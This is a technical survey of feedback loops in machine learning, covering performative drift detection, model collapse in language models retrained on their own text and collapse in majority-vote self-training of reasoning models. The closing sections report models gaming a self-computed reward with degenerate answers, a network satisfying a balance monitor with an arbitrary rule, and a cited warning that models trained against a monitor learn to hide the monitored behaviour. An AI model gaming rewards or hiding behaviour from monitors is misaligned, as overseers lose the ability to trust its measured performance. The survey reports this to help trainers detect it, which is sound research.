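Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated streams of 100,000 cases, divided into 100 trials of 1,000, and ran each setting 50 times. Their generator draws cases from clusters. In a self-fulfilling loop, each correct prediction adds σ to the weight of the case's cluster, which makes similar cases more likely. In a self-defeating loop, each correct prediction subtracts σ. The table gives the percentage of runs with an alarm in two of the experiments.

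| Strength of the loop, σ | Self-defeating loop | Self-fulfilling loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method detected strong loops reliably, but the weakest loops produced no more alarms than trials without a loop. Longer trials improved detection because they gave the loop more time to develop.

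The false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but the upper end is far above the 1% level of each test. This may be partly because groups A and B are not independent. Among cases assigned to a class, the correct and incorrect shares add up to 100%, so if both changes come from the same cases, group B is group A with the signs reversed. The test would then give a false alarm about 7% of the time for each class.

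External drift caused few additional false alarms, but the method missed more real loops when the clusters jumped to new positions more than once per trial. A cluster that slowly crosses from one strip to the other during a trial can also cause a false alarm or hide a loop.

ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector, was better at detecting loops driven by a simple threshold classifier, but it can't distinguish loops from other drift. DDM, which monitors the classifier's error rate, never raised an alarm because the loop did not make the classifier less accurate.

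The researchers also added artificial loops to three real datasets. Detection was almost perfect on the water quality and loan application data, except at the weakest setting, but the method never worked on the credit card fraud data. Only 0.172% of those payments were fraudulent, so the two windows in a trial together contain 0.34 fraud cases on average. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real loop, and Makowski and colleagues knew of no public dataset with known performative drift.

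### Labels and the cost of assigned predictions

CheckerBoard detection needs the true labels of the first and last 100 cases in each trial, or 20,000 of the 100,000 cases in total, so it is not label-free. The labels can arrive late because the test runs only once, at the end. But a lender could not complete the comparison, because rejected applicants never get a label.

Counting the cases in each strip without labels would not be enough in the main experiments, where both classes had self-fulfilling loops. Class 1 cases multiply in one strip while class 0 cases multiply in the other, so the totals may hardly change.

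The larger drawback is that the assigned predictions are wrong about half the time when there are two equally common classes. If the deployed model is right 90% of the time, using assigned predictions instead for 100,000 cases adds about 40,000 errors. That might be tolerable for video recommendations but not for cancer diagnoses. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that another method is needed where deliberate errors are infeasible or unethical.

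Leaving some cases to the model reduces the cost but weakens the test. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when the threshold classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. This classifier creates its own feedback loop, which soon reaches a stable state, so the test has to run before then. An ordinary monitor also stops raising alerts once the system is stable.

### Separating the model's effect from the world's

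Suppose that promotion has no effect on the video site's viewers and the videos are a fad, with interest falling by a quarter every round. The site would record the same numbers as in the table. Cutting promotion would then be a sensible response to the decline, whereas in the original example it causes the decline. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that changes with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution P(x, y) and still need different responses.

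A control group distinguishes the two. If the site keeps promotion at 1 for a random tenth of its viewers, their interest after five rounds is still 0.75 if promotion drives it, but 0.18 if the fad is ending. This assumes that the groups don't influence each other, which may fail if viewers share videos. (For language models retrained on their own text, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a parallel model trained on real text as the control.)

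Observation can be enough to measure the feedback, given further assumptions. Hardt shows that if nothing else changes the data, the strength of the feedback can be calculated from two consecutive retraining steps. In the video example, each change is 0.75 times the last, and this ratio is the effect of promotion on interest. But the fad produces the same ratio without feedback, and Hardt confirms that the calculation fails in general when the environment drifts too.

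*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies predictions that affect outcomes but not inputs. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, past data usually can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the inputs. One exception is a model with only a few possible outputs, such as one that sorts applicants by a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but receive different predictions, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the prediction. Random variation in the predictions also solves the problem, as long as the company records which prediction each person received.

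The variation can be much smaller than in CheckerBoard detection. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, consider a search engine that features results its model classes as news. Featured results get more clicks, and more clicks make them look even more like news. The researchers add a little random noise ν to each prediction and check whether it affects the next prediction ŷ for the same item. If the effect is linear, its estimated size is

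β = Cov(next ŷ, ν) / Var(ν)

Because the noise is independent of everything else, only feedback can connect it to the next prediction. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the part of the next prediction that the current one can't explain has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100,000 items, the standard error of β is about 0.006, so feedback of 0.02 would be detectable. In a pilot study, Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to logged data from a real search engine classifier, and the method recovered the feedback's approximate shape.

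This method uses only the model's predictions, so it needs no labels but can't detect feedback that changes only the outcomes, as when a higher interest rate makes borrowers default. To measure that effect, the bank would have to vary its rates at random and wait to see who repays.

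## A language model retrained on its own text

Developers sometimes train a language model on text that an earlier version of it wrote. They may do this deliberately, to get more training data, or accidentally, by collecting web pages that a language model wrote. This is a case of performative drift, because the model's outputs become part of its next training set. Each model imitates the one before, with no grading, unlike in loops where a model rewards its own answers.

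Each round of retraining can lose a few rare features of the original text. The change from one round to the next may be too small to detect, so the result of monitoring depends heavily on which text serves as the reference.

### A die rolled ten times

Imagine rolling a fair die ten times, making a new die on which each face's probability is its share of those rolls, and then repeating the process with the new die. The chance that a particular face doesn't come up in the first ten rolls is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, and the chance that at least one of the six is missing is 73%. A missing face has zero probability on the next die, so it never comes back. A face that came up once has a probability of 10% on the next die and a 35% chance of disappearing in the next round.

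A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two rolls show different faces. It starts at 83%, and each round multiplies it by 9/10 on average, leaving an average of 29% after ten rounds. Eventually only one face remains. But each face's share, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, stays at one-sixth, because its gains in some repetitions offset its losses in others.

A language model trains on far more than ten examples, but it can still miss rare phrases because language has far more than six outcomes. A phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given sentence has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million sampled sentences. A neural network may still give some probability to a phrase it hasn't seen, so the loss is less final than with a die. It may also give probability to text that no real writer would produce.

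In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that the dice process always ends with a single outcome, and called this kind of degradation model collapse. They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Without the original articles, the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

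These experiments generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare phrases from the start. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos found in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) that beam search makes collapse much worse than random sampling does.

### Keeping the real data

In the dice example, each new set of rolls replaces the old one. If the die maker instead adds the new rolls to all the earlier ones, a face that appeared in the original ten rolls always keeps some share of the total. The chance that two rolls differ then settles at about 70% on average instead of falling to zero.

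Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in small language models that they trained from scratch on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, the error on held-out stories rose. When the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set doesn't explain this, because replacing the data with an equally large synthetic set still made the models worse, though more slowly. (The "real" stories had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

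Rare features can disappear even when the average error is stable. In a similar experiment with an image generator, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

The developer may not even need to know which data are real. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a normal distribution that a model repeatedly estimates from all the data so far. They proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

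Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

With equal batches and a fixed real share r, the sum is r(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit, so even 1% fresh real data in each batch is enough for convergence. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic. When 90% is synthetic, halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of the usual twice as much.

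Other results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with a bounded error, since an error can stop falling without growing. Drayson and colleagues limited the amount of training data per round and found that mixing in text from older generations made almost no difference.

### Frozen and previous-round references

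Suppose a developer monitors one number for each text, such as its length, and each round of training raises the average by 0.05 standard deviations. The developer samples 500 texts per round, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063 standard deviations. The table compares each round with the previous one and with the texts from round 0, which serve as a frozen reference. The z-score is the expected difference divided by its standard error.

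| Round | Total shift | z against previous round | z against round 0 | Chance of an alarm against round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 7.9 | practically 100% |

An alarm occurs when the z-score is beyond 1.96 in either direction, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Comparing neighbouring rounds gives an average of 1.2 alarms in ten rounds, against 0.5 if nothing changes, so the developer could hardly tell whether anything had changed. Detecting a single round's shift with 80% power would take about 6,300 texts per round.

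The ten signed differences add up to the total shift, so a developer who kept them all could recover it. Distances such as the population stability index don't add up this way. For a normal distribution, the index for a shift in the mean is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations. Each round therefore has a true index of 0.0025, and the ten indices sum to 0.025. The index between round 0 and round 10 is 0.25, which is Lewis's threshold for rebuilding a scorecard.

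A frozen reference also has sampling error, which pushes every later comparison in the same direction. But the developer collects the reference only once, so it can be large. With a reference of 50,000 texts from round 0, the z-score in round 10 rises from 7.9 to 11.1.

The reference can be a model instead of a sample. Shumailov and colleagues used the first model they had trained on real articles to measure how predictable later generations' text was. More and more of the text was highly predictable to that model, but some was so strange that the model would never have produced it. These two changes move the average in opposite directions, so a monitor should track the whole distribution of predictability.

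### The cost of freezing when some change is wanted

If the developer wants the monitored number to rise, an alarm based on a frozen reference soon becomes useless. In the example, it would probably go off by round three and then stay on, like the Lending Club alarms, so the developer couldn't use it to tell whether round eight went wrong.

Setting a tolerance delays the constant alarm. If the developer accepts a total shift of 0.3 standard deviations, the shift reaches that limit in round six, and the z-score for the excess is 3.2 by round ten. A tolerance works only if the developer can decide in advance how much change to accept. Updating the reference after every approved round avoids the constant alarm but brings back the problem with comparing neighbouring rounds, so it suits only features that training should change.

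A frozen reference can also do damage if developers use it to select training data. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when institutions such as hospitals keep only the synthetic examples closest to their own real data. A hospital with few young patients would tend to discard synthetic records of young patients because they look unusual. Qiao and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this selection shrinks the variance to zero even when the institution keeps all its earlier data. In their experiments, building the reference from several institutions' data, without sharing the raw records, reduced the loss of diversity.

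### A biomedical study with a control arm

Repeated fine-tuning can change a model even if the data stay the same. To separate this effect from that of synthetic data, a study needs a control arm trained on human text for the same number of rounds. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, September 2026) includes such a control arm.

The researchers used two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The first generation, G0, learned from 5,000 biomedical questions with human answers. In the recursive arm, each of the next three generations learned from its predecessor's answers to the same questions. In the control arm, every generation learned from the original human answers. They ran everything with two random seeds and tested each generation on the same 1,000 expert-labeled questions.

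The context-supported rate and the F1 scores concern facts. The first is the share of diseases and chemicals in an answer that also appear in the research text supplied with the question. The F1 scores measure how well the diseases or chemicals in an answer match those in the human answer. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, while BERTScore and cosine similarity use other language models to compare meaning. The table gives the change from G0 to G3 in points out of 100.

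| Measure | 3B, own answers | 3B, human answers | Difference, 3B | Difference, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-supported rate | −24.1 | +8.6 | −32.7 | −21.9 |
| Disease F1 | −13.4 | +1.0 | −14.4 | −9.2 |
| Chemical F1 | −9.8 | +3.3 | −13.0 | −12.0 |
| Cosine similarity | −8.0 | −1.4 | −6.6 | −4.2 |
| ROUGE-L | −5.6 | +0.7 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| BERTScore | −2.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 |

A developer who watched only BERTScore would have seen a fall of less than three points in the larger model, while factual support fell by 24, although the two scales are not directly comparable. A significance test would still have clearly detected the fall in BERTScore, because it was very consistent across answers. The mean fall was more than 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which gives a z-score of almost 30 with 1,000 answers. The evidence for a fall in disease F1 was much weaker,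 with p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0009, partly because fewer answers could be scored. The text-similarity measures therefore made the change easy to detect but gave little indication of how large it was in factual terms.

Another monitor, the share of repeated three-token sequences, could not have worked because the researchers had set the software to block such repeats. It hardly changed, while the larger model's answers grew from 42 to 60 words and those of its control shrank from 43 to 38.

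In the smaller model, perplexity rose by 11.9 in the control arm and by 9.8 in the recursive arm, so the rise in the recursive arm is not evidence of damage from synthetic data. The smaller model's BERTScore also fell in the control arm, by about 80% as much as in the recursive arm.

The study doesn't show how many answers became wrong. An answer may correctly name a disease that the supplied text doesn't mention, and longer answers have more room for such additions. The study also used only two seeds and two models from one family, which is too few to establish that larger models degrade more. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses a similar human-only arm to study social bias instead of answer quality.

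### When diversity rises

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) recommends watching for falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare entities. The first two signals can be misleading. Drayson and colleagues trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations and measured diversity by how rarely word sequences repeat within a text. Human text scored 88.8 on this measure.

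With tokens sampled at the model's full probabilities, diversity rose from 94.9 to 99.8, but MAUVE, a score out of 100 for similarity to human text, fell from 90 to 7 because the output had become incoherent. With the temperature lowered to 0.9, diversity fell from 87.8 to 25.1. An alarm for low diversity would have missed the first failure, but an alarm for any large departure from the diversity score of human text could have caught both.

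### Checking a corpus before training

Monitoring can also start with the training text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, describe a tool, also from September 2026, that scores an unlabeled corpus before anyone trains on it. The frozen reference is text from before generative models were common. The tool measures three features:

- the variety of words;
- how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare ones;
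- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is.

It combines them into a Mahalanobis distance:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

f lists the corpus's three features, μ is their average in the reference text, and Σ describes how they vary together. If the features were uncorrelated and a corpus were 3 standard deviations from the average on one, 4 on another, and at the average on the third, the distance would be 5. A departure in either direction increases the distance, so unusually high diversity raises it too.

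Developers need to set the threshold with clean text that they haven't used to fit μ and Σ. Myakala and colleagues first set it from the same 15 documents they had used for fitting. For legal, clinical and encyclopedic text, the false-alarm rate was 21% instead of the intended 5%. Repeated sampling from 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in all six types of text, though five of the six were artificial and made from templates.

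There is little evidence that the combined score is useful. In a small test with hand-written repetitive text, its rank correlation with the amount of contamination was 0.93, but word variety alone reached 0.97. The researchers tested no text from repeated generations, so they haven't shown that the score tracks collapse. Removing suspicious text can also be harmful. In a toy experiment, a model learned eight invented facts about equally well with or without the synthetic text. Removing the highest-scoring 75% of the corpus also deleted some of the facts, and recall fell.

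### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (November 2026), Zhang, Du and Luhan tried to predict which loops would lose rare cases. One experiment used small pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. In each round, they trained a new image generator on 72 fresh real pictures and 56 from the previous generator, adding noise to the generated ones.

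After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the share of typical bags, those the classifier recognized most confidently, had fallen to 57% of its original level. The noise had made some T-shirts look like bags to the classifier and had made typical bags harder to recognize. Monitoring the share of each predicted class would not have detected the loss.

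Running the full loop hundreds of times for every possible setting is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues forecast the result from single rounds:

1. Train many generators for one round on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record what each one produces.
2. From these records, calculate the probability of each number of rare examples in the next training set.
3. Repeat the calculation for six rounds, then find the probability that typical rare cases end up below half their original share.

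They finalized the forecasts before running the full loops to check them. For nine of ten types of generator trained on artificial two-dimensional data, the predicted probability was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. In four tests on the clothing pictures, the average error was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for a simple rule that assumes each generator copies the shares in its training data. The better forecasts would not have changed any decision in those four tests, because both methods put all four cases on the same side of the 20% risk limit.

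The method failed for the tenth generator, a standard version of the DDIM diffusion sampler, with an average error of 16.4 points. The generator's outliers accumulated over the rounds until they made up 47% of its output in the rare region, and the single-round records didn't capture this buildup. Zhang and colleagues then devised a check that tracks the typical cases' share of the rare region between rounds three and five. It clearly detected the DDIM problem, but they already knew about that problem. When they applied the check in advance to five other generators, it classed four as stable. Only two of those four met every accuracy criterion, though the other two missed narrowly.

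Forecasts also failed when the noise changed. Based on records from generators trained without noise, the forecast risk of losing the typical bags was 8.8%, but the actual rate with noise was 35.4%. When the common and rare groups were far apart, forecasts that used only the total number of rare examples were off by up to 8.1 percentage points. Counting the typical rare examples separately, at two levels of typicality, reduced the largest error to 3.1 points. Nobody has yet tested the method on a language model. To use it on one, a developer would first have to decide which rare kinds of text to count.

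## A reasoning model trained on its own majority votes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers often improve these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the program normally compares each final answer with a known correct one. Majority-vote training replaces the known correct answer with the model's own most common answer.

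In this self-training loop, the trainer sees the reward rise from the start but cannot see accuracy directly. The trainer therefore needs another way to tell whether the model is improving or its answers are only becoming more consistent.

### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeat these steps:

1. Draw 16 questions and sample 32 attempts at each.
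2. Group the attempts by final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The answer with the largest group becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Subtract the average reward of the other 31 attempts, and update the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely.

Suppose 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12. Each of those 20 scores 1 − 19/31 = 0.39, and each of the other 12 scores 0 − 20/31 = −0.65. If all 32 attempts agree, they all score zero and the model learns nothing more from the question.

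Voting helps when mistakes are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and four different wrong answers 15% of the time each, the right answer usually wins. But if one mistake is more common than the right answer, training reinforces the mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with two possible answers, more attempts make the vote steadier but can't correct it. If the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the vote is wrong 73% of the time with nine attempts and about 95% of the time with 65 attempts.

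### A peak, then a collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Its accuracy on three other sets of competition problems at first rose about as fast as that of a model trained with the correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the base model's accuracy, and then fell sharply. At 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO takes 1,087 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every question.

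The self-reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped as accuracy fell, and neither measurement needs labels. The self-reward is the share of attempts that match their own majority vote. The KL divergence is averaged over the tokens that the trained model writes. Each token contributes r − 1 − ln r, where r is the base model's probability for that token divided by the trained model's. If the trained model gives a token 90% and the base model gives it 30%, that token contributes 0.43. The base model is a frozen reference, like the round-0 texts in the previous section.

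After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a 1 surrounded by unrelated words. This earns the highest possible reward because every answer matches the majority vote.

### Whether the jump gives any warning

Shafayat and colleagues report that the KL divergence jumped exactly when accuracy began to fall, so it gave no advance warning. The jump could still be useful, because a trainer without labels can't see accuracy fall. If the software saves the model every 50 steps, a trainer who is alerted promptly loses little more than 50 steps of training. But the researchers identified the jump by looking back at a finished run. They set no threshold and counted no false alarms, so it isn't clear that a trainer would have recognized it at the time.

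A falling share of correct majority votes is an earlier sign, but measuring it requires labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the majority votes of three Qwen3 models with the correct answers during training. The share fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. When they excluded wrong votes from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that the wrong votes caused most of the damage.

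A small labeled set is enough to find when accuracy peaks during training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, or about 170 questions, and stopped training when accuracy on these was highest. The resulting model's accuracy was close to its peak on all the other test sets. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) also stop training when validation accuracy peaks, because every label-free reward they tried eventually led to collapse.

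### Five rewards and three ways to fail

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four other rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs:

- Self-certainty is higher when the model's probabilities for the next token are far from equal.
- Token-level entropy rewards a low average entropy over the tokens.
- Trajectory-level entropy rewards a high average log probability of the tokens written.
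- Probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an attempt.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model, on DAPO. Majority voting again matched training with correct answers at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts per question and a penalty on KL divergence, and training eventually failed under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

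The rewards failed in three ways, each of which changes a different label-free signal.

| Failure | Rewards | How the reward rises without better answers | Signal that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | Majority voting, self-certainty | The model becomes surer of its answers, right or wrong | Distribution of final answers |
| Very short answers | Probability | Each extra token lowers the product | Average length |
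| Repetition | Both entropy rewards | Repeated text is easy to predict | Share of repeated word sequences |

Multiplying the token probabilities favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token attempt gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token attempt gets 0.00003.

A monitor designed for one of these failures can miss the others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions with majority votes. At step 846 it still reasoned coherently, but on a chemistry question it worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Length and repetition might have looked normal, but the distribution of final answers had changed completely. Entropy is less dependable, since it fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs but rose when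 Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed.

He and colleagues also propose measuring how many steps a model trains before it collapses, as a test that takes little compute of whether the model is worth training with correct answers. They call this measure label-free, but they define collapse as the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy compares the model's rewards with those based on the correct answers.

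### How a vote hardens

He and colleagues derive the effect of a vote on a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives its leading answer. If the vote stayed fixed and training continued until it reached the best possible result, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the weight of a penalty on KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e, or about 2.7. A leading answer at 60% rises to 80% after one round and 92% after two. A real training step makes only part of this change, but on average it always moves in this direction. The formula is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong.

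Experiments show the same hardening. When He et al. trained on four questions separately, with 1,024 attempts per step, the leading answers all rose from 7–15% of attempts to above 98% by step 50. In another experiment, they trained on 25 questions one at a time with the trajectory-level entropy reward, and only three changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats a question as decided once an answer reaches 95%. In the sets trained for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

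### Pooled answers and single questions

A trainer can monitor the final answers pooled across questions or separately for each question. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B. At round 0, the model gives A 60% of the time on half the questions and B 60% of the time on the other half. The table applies the formula with β = 1 and shows the population stability index (PSI) against round 0, along with the accuracy of two models, one whose leading answer is right on 80% of questions and one for which it is right on only 30%.

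| Round | Leading answer's share | Pooled A/B | Pooled PSI | PSI for each question | Accuracy, leader right on 80% | Accuracy, leader right on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 56% | 46% |
| 1 | 80% | 50/50 | 0 | 0.20 | 68% | 38% |
| 2 | 92% | 50/50 | 0 | 0.63 | 75% | 33% |

A pooled monitor detects nothing because the rise in A on half the questions cancels the fall on the other half. Monitoring each question separately reveals the hardening, but gives the same readings for the model that improves and the model that gets worse.

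*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks two label-free numbers for each question. The match rate is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The flip rate is the share of recent steps in which the pseudo-label changed. A question with a high flip rate is still undecided, and a trainer could reduce that question's influence or leave it out. Once a question has settled, the match rate is close to 1 and the flip rate is 0, whether the answer is right or wrong.

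Pooling works much better when all the questions converge on one answer. If the pooled answers go from 50/50 to 99/1, the PSI is 2.25, nine times Lewis's threshold for rebuilding a scorecard. Mathematics problems have far more than two possible answers, but two bins may be enough, one for an answer that is becoming suspiciously common and one for everything else.

The pooled index can move before accuracy does. Suppose training raises the log-odds of A on every question by 1 from its round 1 value. The share of A rises from 80% to 92% on questions that lean toward A, and from 20% to 40% on those that lean toward B. The pooled share rises from 50% to 66%, which gives a PSI of 0.10. If the leading answer is right on 80% of questions in each half, accuracy falls only from 68% to 66%, because the gains where A is correct offset most of the losses where B is correct. In this example, an alarm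 at the usual first warning level would come early enough to prevent most of the damage.

### Why more questions can cause a collapse

He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 questions, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. The formula for a single question can't explain this difference, because it treats each question independently of the others.

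Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the questions share. In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers, and the log-odds of A on question i are

z_i = u_i + λv

The value u_i is specific to one question, v is shared by all questions, and λ is the strength of the shared part. In a language model, v could represent a preference for a particular number or answer format.

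With three attempts per question, the average push on a question's log-odds is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of A. The push favors whichever answer leads. If half the questions lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. Now suppose that chance nudges every question toward A by 0.2 in log-odds:

- If the leading answers were at 60%, the questions that lean toward A now push toward A with a strength of 0.067, and the others push toward B with a strength of 0.025. The net push favors A, so the nudge grows.
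- If the leading answers were at 90%, the strengths are 0.064 toward A and 0.080 toward B. The net push favors B, so the nudge shrinks.

A common bias grows on undecided questions, where the leading answer's share is below about 79%, and shrinks on more decided ones.

The result depends on whether the questions harden before the bias takes over. Training updates u_i only when question i comes up, so each question hardens more slowly in a larger set. It updates v at every step, so the bias grows at the same speed whatever the size of the set. Ding calculates that the bias wins when the number of questions exceeds about

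N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

Here δ is the size of the initial nudge, F₀ is the strength of the push at the starting probability, and F* is its maximum, 0.096. In the simulations, the numerator was effectively about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and leading answers that start at 62%, the formula gives roughly 510 questions. The simulations put the threshold at 536. (It is only a coincidence that this is close to He and colleagues' 512, because Ding chose λ freely.)

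Below the threshold, the model becomes more confident in each question's leading answer, and the pooled answers stay balanced. Above it, the model converges on one answer for all questions. In Ding's simulations, this convergence reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% while the self-reward reached 0.999. The threshold rises steeply with starting confidence, from 189 questions when the leading answers started at 54% to 8,740 when they started at 75%. When they started above 79%, no question's leading answer changed, even after ten times as much training.

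This fits another result from Shafayat and colleagues. They trained on the third of DAPO questions on which the base model's attempts agreed most, and saw no collapse in three passes. Selecting these questions requires no labels. The smaller number of questions may also have helped.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. A version designed so that no common bias could arise did not collapse in any of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong common bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted poorly when a given network would fail. Measurements taken before training ranked the runs by risk fairly well but implied that 46% would collapse, whereas 71% did. One network with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the explanation of He and colleagues' results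 remains a plausible hypothesis.

### A reward that doubles as the monitor

The self-reward costs nothing extra to monitor because the software already computes it. But it reaches similar levels in good and bad runs.

| Training run | Self-reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, all of DAPO | Jumps | Collapses |
| Shafayat and colleagues, easiest third of DAPO | Settles near 0.9 | Stays high for three passes |
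| He and colleagues, 32 questions | Approaches 1 | Stays stable |
| He and colleagues, all of DAPO | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls |
| Ding's model, above the threshold | 0.999 | Falls from 80% to 50% |

An alarm set at 0.9 would go off in healthy runs as well as failed ones. A sudden jump may be more informative than the level, but Shafayat and colleagues saw it only after accuracy had started to fall. The match rate has the same weakness, because a question's average reward in majority-vote training equals the share of its sampled answers that match the most common one.

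A better statistic would have the same problem. Training favors any change to the model that raises the reward, whether it improves the answers or just makes them agree more easily. Once a statistic becomes the reward, a rise in it shows that the training software works but is little evidence of anything else.

Adding the monitor to the reward doesn't solve this. Ding gave the small network a bonus for keeping its pooled answers balanced. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs converged on a single answer, compared with seven of eight without it. But accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned an arbitrary rule that split the questions evenly between the two answers. A pooled monitor would have shown a healthy balance because training had rewarded it. *SimHack* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a model trained against a monitor learns to hide the behavior the monitor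 is meant to catch.

Trainers can weaken the feedback by taking the votes from a frozen model. Shafayat and colleagues computed every pseudo-label once from the base model and trained on these fixed labels. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. A model that answers 1 to everything is then rewarded only on questions where the base model had voted for 1. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) similarly used a frozen base model to set each question's weight, and found that this worked better than updating those weights during training.

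Frozen votes still contain the base model's mistakes, and they don't prevent every collapse. In one extreme test, He and colleagues froze the votes and made 1,024 updates from a single batch of stored attempts. The self-reward reached 1, but accuracy on the test problems fell to zero.

### What a limit on KL divergence can do

KL divergence from the base model is a better monitor than the self-reward because training isn't designed to increase it. A strict limit on it also limits the possible damage, since by Pinsker's inequality no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). If the KL divergence over whole attempts stays below 0.02, accuracy can't fall by more than ten percentage points.

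However, it can't rise by more than ten points either. Software often reports the average per token, which is smaller than the total for the whole attempt. An average of 0.02 over an attempt of 1,000 tokens adds up to 20, which is too large for the inequality to rule anything out.

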